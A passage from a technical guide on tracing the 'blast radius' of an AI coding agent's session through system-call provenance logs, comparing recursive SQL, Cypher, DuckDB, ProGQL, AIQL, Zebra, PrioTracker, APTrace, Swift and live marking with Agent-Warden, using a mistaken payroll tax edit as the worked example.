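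Hossain and colleagues also offer a stronger version, which reduces events by a factor of 9.2 but isn't safe for most session roots. It guarantees correct forward results only from nodes with no incoming edges, such as a network connection or a file that existed before logging began. An agent's process normally has an incoming edge from its parent process.

Suppose two agents read the same settings file and then both write to `report.txt`. The stronger method may discard the second agent's write, because the settings file's influence has already reached the report through the first agent. A forward search from the second agent would miss the report, even though that agent wrote to it directly. Anyone searching a compressed log should find out which guarantee it provides.

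### Folding and grouping

Even without repeated edges, the list may still contain thousands of real items. Nobody needs to read a separate entry for each of the hundreds of compiler processes that a single build command can start, or for each of the thousands of files that installing one package can create.

Suppose the agent in the payroll case had also installed a testing package and run the payroll program's tests. A forward search might then return 12,418 items, which the investigator could group like this:

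| Items found | Number | How to show them | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the new package's folder | 9,600 | One line for the folder | 1 |
| Temporary files, since deleted | 1,900 | One line with the number of files | 1 |
| Short-lived processes | 850 | One line for each of six commands | 6 |
| Files in the build folder | 60 | One line for the folder | 1 |
| Everything else | 8 | One line each | 8 |
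| Total | 12,418 | | 17 |

The reader sees 17 lines and can open any of them to get the full list. Grouping removes no items, so it doesn't change precision or recall.

The investigator should group items only after the search has finished. If the search treated a whole folder as one node, it would mark a program as affected for reading an old, unchanged file there, because the agent had edited a different file in the folder. Merging all processes with the same name would cause similar errors, since one compiler run would seem to influence every later one.

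SLEUTH merges processes by name for display, ignoring their process numbers and command-line arguments. This may work for an attacker's unusual programs, but a coding agent runs many of its commands through `bash` or `python`, and a reader would learn very little from a single line for all of them. Grouping processes under the tool call that started them is better, using the fork events and any links the investigator has made to the agent's log. A line such as "Ran the payroll tests: 410 processes" is easier to understand than a list of process numbers.

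Groups can also hide something important. A few kinds of item should therefore get their own line:

- A process that is still running after its command has finished.
- A file that existed before the session, in a folder where everything else is new.
- A file that a program outside the group later read.
- Anything sent to another machine.

For example, if the agent installed the testing package and then edited one of its files by hand, the edited file should be listed separately from the 9,600 others. Deleted temporary files need the same care, because a program may have read or run one before it was deleted. Hossain's team describe an earlier system, LogGC, that discards temporary files only if one process had exclusive use of them. The same condition would be sensible for folding temporary files into one line.

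Besides grouping results by folder or command, a tool can divide the dependency graph into smaller graphs and summarize each one, as DEPCOMM does according to *DEHYDRATOR* (2025). A summary of a blast radius needs a link to the complete list of files, because someone may have to restore all of them.

### Ranking the list

The investigator can also rank the items, putting those most worth checking first. Ranking a damaged file too low delays its discovery, whereas wrongly filtering it out removes it from the list.

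A score can be useful for deciding what to look at first but too inaccurate for deciding what to delete. DepImpact's graphs had about 34,000 entry nodes on average, and it gave the true origins of the attacks an average rank of 2.41, compared with about 13,000 for random ordering. But when Shao's team filtered edges using weights based on the same three measures, they lost 43% of the critical ones. These were separate tests, and DepImpact ranks possible causes, not effects.

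Distance from the session is the easiest way to rank a blast radius, but not a very good one. SLEUTH's costs would put the shell's log file above `app.bin`, even though a faulty program that people are using is probably more urgent. It makes more sense to rank items by how much harm they could do:

1. Programs and scripts that will run again, and anything that controls who can log in.
2. Data that has left the machine or that other people are already using.
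3. Files that existed before the session and now have different contents.
4. Backups and archives, which can bring the damage back later.
5. New files that only the agent's own commands have used.
6. Logs, caches and status files.

In the payroll case, the compiled program would come first, followed by the payslips, `tax.c` and the archive. A status file where the build service wrote only the time would be near the bottom. The order should depend on the incident. If the agent had printed a password, the log files would belong near the top.

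A ranked list can still act like a filter if nobody reads to the end. If the investigator has time for only the first 100 lines, the incident record should include where they stopped and how many items they left unchecked.

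## Writing the query for SQL and graph databases

Investigators who expect to search the same log more than once usually load it into a database, so that a query can look up one node's events without reading the rest of the log. A relational database such as PostgreSQL stores data in tables and takes queries in SQL. A graph database such as Neo4j stores nodes and edges directly and has its own query language, Cypher. The obvious SQL query for a forward search gives the right answer but may do a lot of unnecessary work. The obvious Cypher query may do even more, and small changes to it make it list the wrong files.

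### Tables and indexes

A forward search needs only two tables:

```sql
CREATE TABLE nodes (
    id    text PRIMARY KEY,
    kind  text,            -- process, file, filename or socket
    name  text,
    host  text
);
CREATE TABLE events (
    id          bigint PRIMARY KEY,
    source      text REFERENCES nodes,
    target      text REFERENCES nodes,
    type        text,      -- read, write, fork and so on
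    start_time  bigint,
    end_time    bigint
);
CREATE INDEX ON events (source, end_time);
CREATE INDEX ON events (target, start_time);
CREATE INDEX ON nodes (host, name);
```

Each event runs in the direction of influence, so the program that loads the log has to store a read with the file as the source. The node's `id` should be a lasting identifier, such as a file's device, inode and version. Zebra, the log-search system by Yang and colleagues, identifies a file by its path and a process by its program name and process number. Identifying files by path would treat the old and new versions of `tax.c` as one file after `sed` renames its temporary file to `tax.c`.

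The first index matters most for a forward search because it lets the database go straight to the events that leave a node after its marking time. It uses the end time because a memory mapping that began before the marking time can still carry influence afterward. The second index does the same for backward tracking, and the third helps the investigator find the root by name.

The importer that Shao and colleagues built for ProGQL inserts about 3,000 events a second on a hard disk and 8,000 on a solid-state drive. At those rates, loading their main log of 28 million events would take about two and a half hours on the hard disk and one hour on the solid-state drive.

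### The search as a recursive SQL query

SQL can follow a chain of unknown length with a recursive query. This one searches the ten-event log, using the short node names as IDs:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE reached(node, marked_at) AS (
    SELECT id, CAST(0 AS bigint)
    FROM nodes WHERE id = 'A'
  UNION
    SELECT e.target, GREATEST(e.start_time, r.marked_at)
    FROM reached r
    JOIN events e
      ON e.source = r.node AND e.end_time > r.marked_at
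)
SELECT node, MIN(marked_at) AS marked_at
FROM reached
WHERE node <> 'A'
GROUP BY node;
```

The part before `UNION` supplies the session root. The database then runs the part after `UNION` repeatedly, each time using only the rows that the previous round added. DuckDB (2026) calls these rows the frontier. The search ends when a round adds no new rows.

| Round | Rows added |
|---|---|
| Start | A at t0 |
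| 1 | S at t1 |
| 2 | `utils.py` at t3, L at t6 |
| 3 | B at t4, K at t7 |
| 4 | `app.bin` at t5, `archive.tar` at t8, `other.bin` at t10 |
| 5 | None |

These are the same eight descendants that the scan found.

The query also handles the eleventh event, in which the agent contacts the build service directly at t11. The first round adds a row for B at t11, and the third adds another for B at t4. The database follows both rows, and the query's last step reports the earlier time.

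`UNION` removes any row that exactly matches an earlier one, which is necessary because long events can create loops. Suppose an editor has `utils.py` mapped for both reading and writing when the agent changes the file at t3. The query marks the editor at t3 because of the file, then marks the file at t3 because of the editor. `UNION` drops this repeated row and the search ends, but `UNION ALL` keeps duplicates, so the search would never end. Crunchy Data's *7.8. WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, warns about such endless loops.

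Adding a column that counts steps from the root can bring the problem back, because the two repeated rows then have different step counts and `UNION` keeps both. A query with a step counter therefore also needs a maximum number of steps.

### Keeping only the earliest time

A forward search needs only the earliest marking time for each node, but `UNION` keeps every distinct time. Suppose the shell writes to its log file 10,000 times and a monitoring program then reads the file 1,000 times. The query adds a row for the log file for each of the 10,000 writes. In the next round it pairs every row with every read, producing 10 million combinations, and then discards all but 1,000. If it had kept only the first write, it would have produced only 1,000 combinations.

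PostgreSQL doesn't allow the natural solution, which is to take the minimum time for each node inside the recursion. According to *The recursive CTE*, a page in Yugabyte's manual for its PostgreSQL-compatible database, a recursive query can't use `GROUP BY` or aggregate functions such as `MIN` on the table it is building, although it can use them on other tables. Allowing `MIN` there wouldn't fully solve the problem, because each round reads only the rows from the previous round. If an earlier round had already found B at t4, a later round would still add a row for B at t11.

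#### A loop over a frontier table

The alternative is to keep the marks in an ordinary table and repeat one non-recursive statement. Yugabyte uses a loop of this kind to explain how recursive queries work. For forward tracking in PostgreSQL, it could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TEMP TABLE marks (
    node text PRIMARY KEY, marked_at bigint,
    reached_by bigint, round int
);
INSERT INTO marks VALUES ('A', 0, NULL, 0);

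-- Run with n = 1, 2, 3 ... until it changes no rows
INSERT INTO marks AS m
SELECT DISTINCT ON (e.target)
       e.target, GREATEST(e.start_time, f.marked_at), e.id, :n
FROM marks f
JOIN events e
  ON e.source = f.node AND e.end_time > f.marked_at
WHERE f.round = :n - 1
ORDER BY e.target, GREATEST(e.start_time, f.marked_at)
ON CONFLICT (node) DO UPDATE
SET marked_at  = EXCLUDED.marked_at,
    reached_by = EXCLUDED.reached_by,
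    round      = EXCLUDED.round
WHERE EXCLUDED.marked_at < m.marked_at;
```

`DISTINCT ON` picks the earliest arrival at each node in the current round. If the node is already in the table, the last line replaces its time only when the new time is earlier. This update also changes the round number, so the node joins the next frontier and the search visits it again. In the eleven-event log, this happens to the build service in round 3.

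The loop keeps one row per node, however many times a program writes to a file, and keeps the `reached_by` record for each mark. Its main disadvantage is that it needs a short script or database procedure to repeat the statement.

DuckDB, a database that runs inside another program instead of on a server, can do this in a single query. Since version 1.3, its recursive queries can include a `USING KEY` clause. As DuckDB's *USING KEY in Recursive CTEs* (2025) explains, the results then work like a dictionary, with one row per key that later rounds can overwrite. With the node as the key, each row could hold that node's earliest marking time. The query still has to compare the new time with the stored one, or a later time could overwrite an earlier one. *How DuckDB is USING KEY to Unlock Recursive Query Performance* (Bamberg, Hirn and Grust, 2025) reports much smaller result tables and shorter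 running times than with ordinary recursion.

PostgreSQL may eventually support graph queries directly, but that won't help with this problem soon. According to Neon's *SQL/PGQ has been reverted from PostgreSQL 19*, the developers removed the feature on September 7, 2026, and it can return in version 20 at the earliest. In *SQL/PGQ*, a message to the developers' mailing list, chris (2026) reported that the test version could match only fixed-length paths, but the paths in a blast radius vary in length.

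### The same search in Cypher

In Cypher, a pattern can match a chain of several edges. If the graph has the same fields as the SQL tables, the search looks like this:

```
MATCH path = (a:Node {id: 'A'})-[:EVENT*1..6]->(n:Node)
WITH n, relationships(path) AS es
WHERE all(i IN range(1, size(es) - 1)
          WHERE es[i-1].start_time < es[i].end_time)
RETURN n.id, min(last(es).start_time) AS marked_at
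```

The first line matches every path of one to six events that starts at the agent. The `WHERE` clause keeps a path only if each event can influence the next. On the ten-event log, the query builds ten paths, rejects the two that go through the editor, and returns the correct eight nodes. One of the rejected paths continues from the editor to `notes.md`, even though the search could have stopped at the editor.

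That waste is trivial with ten events, but the number of paths multiplies at every step. If a shell writes a file 100 times, and a program then reads it 100 times before writing 100 times to an output file, those 300 events form a million paths. Forward tracking needs only one of them to put the output file on the list. DuckDB's manual says that listing every path is usually impractical and suggests skipping nodes the search has already visited, but this can lose descendants in forward tracking.

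Yang and colleagues found that Cypher queries with no limit on path length rarely finished and often ran out of memory, even on graphs of about 1,000 edges. They limited paths to three steps for their speed tests. The same limit would remove `app.bin`, `other.bin` and `archive.tar` from the ten-event result.

#### How the wrong events get in

The time condition is easy to get wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that Cypher's path patterns can apply the same condition to every edge, such as "the event is a write", but can't apply a condition that relates one edge to the next. An investigator might therefore require only that every event happen after the session began. The editor's read at t2 and its write to `notes.md` at t9 both meet that condition, so the query returns ten nodes instead of eight.

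Comparing each event with the one before it fixes this for instantaneous events. For long events, the query can still wrongly mark files like `old.idx`, which the search indexer finished writing before the agent changed anything. The investigator could instead calculate the marking time along each path, but the amount of work stays the same if the database builds the paths first.

APOC, an add-on library for Neo4j, offers more control over how paths grow. The Cypher query that Shao and colleagues wrote for their comparison uses an APOC setting that limits the search to one visit per node. Their query then looks up each node's events separately, but in a simple forward search the setting would act like a "visited" flag, and the search would miss `app.bin` and `other.bin` in the eleven-event log.

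It is safer to go one step at a time in Cypher too. After giving the root a marking time of 0, the investigator repeats this query until it returns 0:

```
MATCH (s:Node)-[e:EVENT]->(t:Node)
WHERE s.marked_at IS NOT NULL AND e.end_time > s.marked_at
WITH t, min(CASE WHEN e.start_time > s.marked_at
                 THEN e.start_time
                 ELSE s.marked_at END) AS m
WHERE t.marked_at IS NULL OR m < t.marked_at
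SET t.marked_at = m
RETURN count(t)
```

The ten-event log takes five runs, including a final run that changes nothing. The query writes its marks into the graph, so it should run on a copy of the evidence, with a different property name for each session. Each run also rechecks every marked node. Numbering the rounds, as the SQL loop does, would avoid this.

### ProGQL

ProGQL adds a step-by-step search to Cypher's syntax. The main part of a forward search looks like this, with the variables renamed:

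```
BFS (e IN forward(root) | MATCH s = src(e)
     WHERE e.endtime > min(collect(i IN in(s) | i.starttime)))
YIELD result
```

`BFS` stands for breadth-first search. The search accepts an event *e* from node *s* if *e* ends after the earliest start of any event leading into *s*. It tests this condition at every step, so it never continues from an event it has rejected. The investigator can add other conditions in the same place, such as a latest date or a file to ignore.

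The condition has to refer only to incoming events that the search has already found, as in the method Shao and colleagues describe. If it counted every incoming event in the log, the search would include the editor's read at t2 just because someone had edited `utils.py` the day before.

#### Where the time condition is too loose

For instantaneous events, a node's marking time is the time of its earliest incoming event, so ProGQL's condition matches the marking-time rule. For long events, ProGQL's condition accepts some events that the rule rejects. In the indexer example, the event leading into the indexer is the mapping, which started at 14:00. ProGQL accepts the write to `old.idx` because it came later, at 14:01. The marking-time rule rejects the write because it gives the indexer a time of 14:03.

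This error only makes the list longer, because any event that the marking-time rule accepts also passes ProGQL's looser test. An investigator can therefore use ProGQL for the large search, then load the events it returns into the frontier loop to remove items like `old.idx`.

ProGQL's engine keeps a queue of nodes and adds the node at the other end of each event it accepts. The search is complete only if a node returns to the queue when an earlier event reaches it. The eleven-event log is a quick way to test an installation, and the result should include both `app.bin` and `other.bin`.

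#### Joining results from several hosts

ProGQL can combine the results of separate searches with `UNION`, which keeps everything, or `INTERSECT`, which keeps only what they share. For one staged attack that stole passwords, Shao and colleagues used `INTERSECT` within each of two hosts and joined the results into a graph of 124 nodes and 282 edges. Someone listing everything a session affected would skip `INTERSECT` and join the full forward results with `UNION`.

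`UNION` doesn't find the connection between the hosts, so the query in the password example specifies a particular network event on the second host as a separate starting point. A plain SQL query can follow the connection itself if the investigator stores each matched send and receive as one event between the two processes, with a separate column for each machine's time. The query can then mark the receiver using the time on its own machine, as before.

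#### Speed compared with Cypher

On three attacks that each involved more than one host, ProGQL took 21 seconds on average and equivalent Cypher queries took 478 seconds. ProGQL used 1.8 GB of memory, compared with 3.0 GB for Cypher. These logs were small, with about 250,000 events. On the larger logs, the Cypher queries didn't finish within two hours.

These times are for complete investigations that combined backward and forward searches, so they don't show how much faster a forward search alone would be. Cypher needed 32 queries where ProGQL needed one, partly because it had to repeat the forward search for each of 15 possible origins on each host. Shao and colleagues also wrote the Cypher versions themselves and ran them on Neo4j 3.5, an old release. Newer releases have more ways to test conditions while extending a path, so the gap may be smaller now.

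Another comparison used ProGQL and Cypher to run a single search backward from the stolen password archive. The results looked much the same up to eight steps. At nine steps, ProGQL returned 119 nodes and 2,998 edges, while Cypher returned 138 nodes and 6,600 edges. Cypher continued along paths through login libraries, name lookups and background network activity because it applied the time limits only after building the paths.

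The number of edges more than doubled, but the number of nodes rose by only 16%. The increase in nodes better measures the extra work for someone checking a list of files and processes. However, this figure comes from one backward search, and the difference might be larger in a forward search.

#### Memory

DepImpact, the tool that scores edges by their likely connection to an alert, loads the whole log into memory, while ProGQL's engine queries the database only for the edges of the node it is examining. Shao and colleagues report average memory use of 38.8 GB for DepImpact and 5.1 GB for ProGQL on Neo4j.

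The DepImpact average excludes the attack on which the tool ran out of memory, while the ProGQL average includes it. On the 13 attacks that both tools finished, ProGQL averaged about 3.6 GB, and DepImpact used closer to 11 times as much. Nearly all of the saving came from the large logs. On the three small logs, both tools used roughly 1.5 to 2.3 GB, and DepImpact was faster, at about 10 seconds against ProGQL's 16 to 23. If the log fits easily in memory, a database may not be worth the trouble.

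#### Which database to put underneath

ProGQL works with several databases. Shao and colleagues ran all 14 attack queries on five of them, with a limit of two hours each.

| Database | Type | Average time | Average memory | Queries finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo4j | Graph | 224 s | 5.1 GB | 14 |
| PostgreSQL | Relational | 241 s | 2.9 GB | 14 |
| MyRocks | Relational | 392 s | 2.7 GB | 14 |
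| MariaDB | Relational | 410 s | 2.5 GB | 13 |
| Nebula | Graph | 939 s | 2.6 GB | 13 |

Shao and colleagues recommend Neo4j if memory isn't a problem and PostgreSQL if it is. Neo4j needed up to 25 GB of memory, and PostgreSQL needed up to 15 GB. The difference in speed was small, and each was faster on seven of the 14 attacks. A team that already runs PostgreSQL has little reason to set up a graph database just for forward tracking.

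### AIQL

AIQL (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier query language for attack investigation. The investigator writes out each step of a path, and the `forward` keyword requires the events to happen in that order. It doesn't start an open-ended search. In the paper's example, a copy program writes a malicious script to a web server's folder, the web server reads it, and a process on another host connects to the server and writes the script to that host's disk.

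This is useful for testing a suspicion. In the payroll case, an AIQL query could check whether the build service read `tax.c` after the agent's edit and then wrote a new payroll program. It couldn't find the whole blast radius, because the investigator would have to know every path in advance.

AIQL gets much of its speed from how it stores and searches the log. It divides the data by day and by groups of hosts, so a query about one machine and one day can skip the rest. It runs the most specific part of the query first and uses the results to narrow the other parts. Dividing the log by day would help any forward search, because the search can skip everything before the session except long events that were still in progress when the session began.

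Gao and colleagues used 26 queries over 119 GB of data to investigate a staged attack. The queries took 170.5 seconds in total in AIQL, 21,130 seconds in PostgreSQL, and 27,044 seconds in Neo4j. PostgreSQL and Neo4j had the same indexes as AIQL but didn't divide the data by day and host. When PostgreSQL used storage similar to AIQL's, it was still about 40 times slower on a second set of queries. AIQL's advantage came from complicated queries, and PostgreSQL was slightly faster on the first stage of the attack, which needed one simple query. Most of these tests were searches for known patterns of events, so they are weak evidence of how fast forward tracking would be.

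### Zebra

Zebra's query language, TSTL, does have open-ended tracking. A forward search in it could look like this:

```
result = forwardtrack root from db(buildserver)
         exclude nodes where name like "bash_history"
         limit step 5;
```

A query can start from the result of an earlier one. The investigator can also search within a saved result, which stays in memory, and join or intersect several results. This is useful for looking at part of the graph, excluding something irrelevant and searching again.

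`exclude` removes more than Taser's white list does, because Zebra leaves an excluded file out of the result. If the shell history were excluded and the agent had written a password into it, the investigator wouldn't see that file in the result.

The graphs for the 22 test cases that used such filters had 51,056 nodes in total, compared with 845,420 without filters. Yang and colleagues checked that the filtered graphs still contained the full sequence of each attack. They didn't check whether the filters had removed other files that the attacks affected, which someone measuring a blast radius needs to know.

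#### Merged events

Zebra is more likely than ProGQL to list items like `old.idx`, because it merges repeated events before storing them, and a merged event can last for hours. Suppose a monitoring program reads `utils.py` every half second from 13:00 to 15:00. Zebra stores these reads as one two-hour read. If the agent changes `utils.py` at 14:03, Zebra's time condition also includes a status file that the program wrote at 13:30. Running the marking-time rule on the result would remove the status file.

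#### How much faster it is

Zebra takes events from a queue and runs a small, non-recursive query for each one. Yang and colleagues report that its tracking was, on average, 27.7 times faster than recursive SQL and 281 times faster than Cypher with the three-step limit. Those averages exclude queries that timed out.

In the smaller cases, the difference in actual time matters less than the ratio suggests. Of the cases the researchers staged themselves, 22 had tracking queries. Recursive SQL took between 1 and 5 seconds on these and Zebra took about 1 second or less, a saving too small for most investigators to learn a new language. The difference was important on five larger cases from DARPA's data. Recursive SQL took between one and four minutes on three of them and reached the 30-minute limit on the other two, which Zebra finished in 22 and 31 seconds.

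Yang and colleagues blame the slow SQL on full table scans and large numbers of joins. They mention indexes on file names, program names and network addresses, but not on an event's source and time. If their event tables had no index like the first one above, recursive SQL could run considerably faster than it did in these tests.

Zebra was faster on PostgreSQL than on Neo4j in every tracking test that used both, while ProGQL was slightly faster on Neo4j. A likely reason is that ProGQL follows edges through Neo4j's own programming interface, whereas Zebra sends Neo4j many small Cypher queries. Yang and colleagues estimated that each DARPA case would take about 20 days to load into Neo4j and left those tests out, but Shao and colleagues loaded DARPA logs into Neo4j in batches.

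### Choosing a tool

| Job | Suitable tool | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| List one session's blast radius from a modest log | Recursive SQL | Files with thousands of repeated writes |
| Search a large log, or explain how each item got its mark | Frontier loop in PostgreSQL | Needs a script to repeat the statement |
| Search an exported log on a laptop | DuckDB with `USING KEY` | The query must reject later marking times |
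| Search a log that is already in Neo4j | One-step Cypher loop | Writes marks into the graph |
| Check one suspected chain of events | AIQL, or a fixed path in Cypher | Finds only the chain described |
| Combine searches from several hosts | ProGQL | Long events, and a separate starting point on each host |
| Explore a large result in stages | Zebra | Merged events, and files identified by path |

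## Getting an answer quickly, during or after the run

A forward search over a stored log can be fast when the result is small, as King and colleagues showed in 2005 with a search that took 26 seconds. Investigations with ProGQL took a few minutes on average. A plain search of a whole company's logs can still be running a day later. An investigator can save time by searching the log in a better order or by keeping the most useful part of it in memory. The other approach is to mark affected files and processes while the agent runs, so that a list of them already exists when someone asks for it.

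### Searching unusual events first

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Timely Causality Analysis for Enterprise Security*, present PrioTracker, a tool for searching under a deadline. It keeps a queue of events to explore and always takes the one with the highest priority. When time runs out, it returns what it has found so far. For a forward search, the priority of an event is

0.27 × rareness + 0.73 × fanout score

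- **Rareness** is 1 if the company's machines have never produced the same kind of event before. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the number of past occurrences. PrioTracker counts an event at most once per machine per week, so an attacker can't make it look common by repeating it thousands of times in one day.
- **Fanout score** is 1 divided by the number of events that lead directly onward from this one. If the event writes to a file that nothing has read or executed, the score is 0.3.

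Fanout has the larger weight because one event with ten thousand onward events can use up all the available time. A narrow path takes little time to explore, even if it turns out to be irrelevant. In one staged theft, copying the stolen file to another machine also set off a long series of routine login scripts there. PrioTracker found the whole theft within 31 events, while a breadth-first search needed 174 because it kept returning to the scripts.

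The test data covered 150 office computers for one week and came to 2.5 billion events, or about 1 TB. Liu and colleagues staged eight attacks and let each search run for up to a day. The table shows how long each method took to find all the events the researchers considered critical to the attack.

| Attack | Critical events | Breadth-first | PrioTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 14 | 9 s | 1 s |
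| Data theft | 13 | 17 s | 3 s |
| Phishing email | 148 | 62 s | 64 s |
| Web server break-in | 25 | 2 min | 12 s |
| Illegal file storage | 12 | 28 min | 14 min |
| Malicious source code | 25 | 42 min | 6 min |
| Stolen password file | 15 | Over a day | 84 s |
| Altered grades | 37 | Over a day | 40 min |

After a day, the breadth-first search was still missing 40% and 62% of the critical events in the last two cases. But in the password case it had found only 2,718 events by then, about one every 32 seconds. King and Chen's search returned more than 2,718 events in 26 seconds, so slow database lookups probably account for much of the delay. The gap might be smaller with a better index.

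The times also depend on knowledge that an investigator wouldn't have. PrioTracker had found everything critical in the password case after 84 seconds, but only someone who already knew the attack could tell that. In six of the eight cases, neither method had finished the full search after a day.

#### When the damage looks ordinary

PrioTracker postpones common events without discarding them. For example, if an agent changes the shell history, PrioTracker puts the new shells that read it at the back of the queue, whereas a white list would exclude them. Events that the search hasn't reached by the deadline are missing from the result but are still in the database.

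The postponed events may be the ones that matter. The phishing attack ended with two ordinary-looking commands, which PrioTracker reached last, after more than 3,000 other events. Tracking the payroll mistake has the same problem. Suppose the build service has written the payroll program every week for a year, 100 events lead onward from the latest version, and the agent also wrote a scratch file with a new name that nothing has read.

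| Event | Rareness | Fanout score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes the scratch file | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Build service writes the payroll program | 1/52 | 1/100 | 0.01 |

PrioTracker would probably explore the harmless file long before the faulty program, because the researchers chose its weights to find as many rare events as possible within an hour. Liu and colleagues say the tool could use other scores. For an agent's mistake, a better score would give high priority to programs that other people run.

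#### What an unfinished search leaves unknown

If a priority search stops early, every item on its list is still a descendant under the chosen rules. Items missing from the list may also be descendants that the search had not yet reached. Some marking times may be too late, because the search might have found an earlier route if it had continued.

The earliest-first search, which always expands the node with the earliest marking time, gives a clearer partial answer. If it stops when the next node in the queue has a marking time of 18:00, it has found every descendant marked before 18:00. In the payroll case, the list would include the compiled program but not the archive, and the investigator could write at the top that it covers nothing after 18:00. It makes sense to use a priority search to decide what to look at immediately and an earliest-first search to produce the list for the incident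 record.

### Getting partial results in time windows

*APTrace*, by Gui, Li and colleagues, addresses a different kind of delay, the wait between updates to the investigator's screen. The tool searches backward and shows each new part of the graph as it finds it. A plain search can get stuck on one busy object because it queries the database for that object's entire history at once. APTrace divides the history into time windows and retrieves them one at a time, starting with those closest to the alert.

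Each window is twice as long as the one before it. If the history covers a time *T* and there are *k* windows, the shortest lasts *T* / (2ᵏ − 1). With 30 days of history and eight windows, the nearest window covers about 2.8 hours and the farthest about 15 days. The nearest windows are short because related events tend to be close together in time, so most of the results are there.

Gui and colleagues tested APTrace on a company's logs from 256 machines, which produced 538 million events a day and more than 13 TB in three months. They searched backward from 200 randomly chosen events and measured the waits between updates.

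| Method | Average wait | 95% of waits were under | 99% of waits were under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without windows | 7 s | 613 s | 1,149 s |
| With windows | 2 s | 9 s | 19 s |

These figures don't mean that the whole search finishes sooner. Without windows, 36% of the searches hit a two-hour limit, and splitting the work into smaller requests doesn't reduce the total. The investigator saves time by using early results to adjust the search. APTrace lets them pause it, change its conditions and continue without starting again, as long as the starting point stays the same.

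Two newly hired analysts used it to investigate five staged attacks. In one, they saw early on that the search was heading into hundreds of shared program libraries. They checked that nobody had tampered with the libraries, excluded them and resumed. Later they excluded a file-searching program in the same way, and after ten minutes and about 140 events they reached the phishing email that had started the attack. All five investigations took ten minutes or less, while unrestricted searches for the same attacks were still running after four hours.

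A backward search can stop when it finds the cause. A forward search for a blast radius has no such end point, but the windows would still be useful. Suppose an investigator at 09:00 searches forward from the edit to `tax.c` at 14:03 the day before, using eight windows. The build at 14:10 falls in the second window, which ends at about 14:16, so the investigator would learn about the faulty program almost immediately. The backup at 02:00 falls in the eighth, which starts at about 23:30. If the investigator stopped before that window, they would miss the archive but know which hours they hadn't searched.

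### Keeping the suspicious part in memory

Reading from disk is slow, and a company's log is too large to keep in memory. *This is Why We Can't Cache Nice Things* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes Swift, which builds the graph as events arrive and keeps only a small part of it in memory.

Swift keeps recently used nodes in memory because new events usually depend on recent ones. In the researchers' data, 98% of new events depended directly on something less than 15 minutes old. Swift moves a node to disk after it has gone unused for a while, unless the node lies on one of the 3,000 most suspicious paths in the company. It can still fetch a node from disk when a new event involves it, so the backup job's read of `tax.c` 12 hours later would connect to the agent's edit.

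To rank the paths, Swift gives each event a normality score between 0 and 1, based on the company's past activity. Leaving aside a normalizing factor, a path's suspicion score is 1 minus the product of its events' normality scores. For example, if the product is 0.2, adding an event with a normality score of 0.5 lowers it to 0.1 and raises the suspicion score from 0.8 to 0.9. Swift needs only one multiplication to update the product when a path grows, however long the path is.

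Hassan and colleagues ran Swift on ten days of logs from 191 machines, containing about a billion events and totaling more than 1 TB. Swift needed roughly 300 MB of memory for its stored graph. It returned a graph for each of ten staged attacks in less than 3 milliseconds. The researchers' version of NoDoze, an earlier tool that reads from disk, took between 30 seconds and 4.6 minutes. Ranking all 140 security alerts from the ten days took Swift about a minute and NoDoze about five hours.

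Speed matters more for a queue of alerts than for a single incident, where a person will need longer to read the result than the few minutes saved. Hassan and colleagues estimate that 10,000 alerts, about a week's worth for some organizations, would take 166 hours of computing with NoDoze and 16 minutes with Swift.

The millisecond times are for Swift's concise query, which reads only from memory. On average, memory held about 0.04% of a day's events and 90% of the events that belonged to the attack. In a ransomware attack on a database server, 14% of the attack's events had gone to disk, including those involving temporary files that looked normal because the server often creates them. Raising the limit from 3,000 paths to 5,000 kept all the attack's events in memory.

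A wrong tax rate in a source file would be harder to trace quickly. Editing a source file, compiling it and backing it up are among the most normal things that happen on a developer's machine, so Swift would probably move the records of all three to disk. The investigator would then need the slower complete query, which reads both memory and disk.

A search can also be fast because its graph is less detailed. In *NovaFabric*'s test on an artificial graph with 10 million edges, 99% of blast-radius queries following up to five steps finished within 45.5 milliseconds. The graph links whole agent runs to their inputs, so a query can quickly show which later runs used a faulty file. An investigator would still need the operating system's events to find out what those runs changed.

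### Marking files while the agent runs

Agent-Warden avoids the search by keeping marks up to date as events happen. Before the session, someone designates the agent's process as a root. Cui and colleagues then use four rules to spread its mark:

- When a marked process starts a child, the child gets a mark.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets a mark.
- When a process reads a marked file, the process gets a mark.
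- When a marked child exits, its parent gets a mark.

Marks persist when a process loads a new program or a file is renamed. Each event needs one lookup and at most one update, which take about the same time regardless of how many events came before or how many files are already marked. Agent-Warden also sends the resulting edges to a separate program outside the kernel, which builds the graph without making the original process wait.

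Cui and colleagues' test with the renamed file shows why the file needs its own mark. The unrelated monitoring script started the program `cat` to read the file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. Agent-Warden still marked `cat` in every run, because the file kept its mark after the process that wrote the file had ended.

The slowdown on the synthetic workload depended on the machine. On the faster machine, the two storage designs slowed the workload by 0.2% and 1.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. On the slower machine, which has an ARM processor, both slowed it by 3.5%. A long compilation would be a useful further test because it has a different mix of computing and file access.

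Live marks can keep spreading after the session ends. In the payroll case, the mark has reached the agent's own processes and `tax.c` by 14:05. It reaches the build service at 14:10 and the payroll program at 14:11. The tracker therefore has to keep running for as long as the damage could spread, and its list is correct only up to the moment someone reads it.

#### How marks get lost

Agent-Warden has two storage designs. One is a table indexed by process number, and the tracker has to delete old entries before the kernel reuses their numbers. The other attaches marks to the kernel's own objects, which avoids that work, but a file's mark disappears if the kernel drops the inode from memory or the machine restarts.

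This was tested with a delay of only tens of seconds, but the payroll backup runs 12 hours after the edit. A busy build server reads huge numbers of files in 12 hours and may well need the memory. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks in extended attributes, small pieces of information that a filesystem keeps on disk with a file. The marks would then survive a restart but require extra writes.

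Besides memory mappings, the prototype does not track pipes, network connections or io_uring, a newer Linux method for reading and writing files, so it never marks anything a session affects only through them. In the payroll case, it could mark the backup job but not the archive on the other server.

#### How marks spread too far

The rule for exiting children causes the opposite problem. Suppose the monitoring script from the test runs all day and starts a new `cat` for each file it checks:

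| Time | Event | What gets a mark |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | The script starts `cat`, which reads the agent's file | This `cat` |
| 15:00 | That `cat` exits | The script |
| 15:05 | The script starts another `cat` to check `disk.conf` | The new `cat` |
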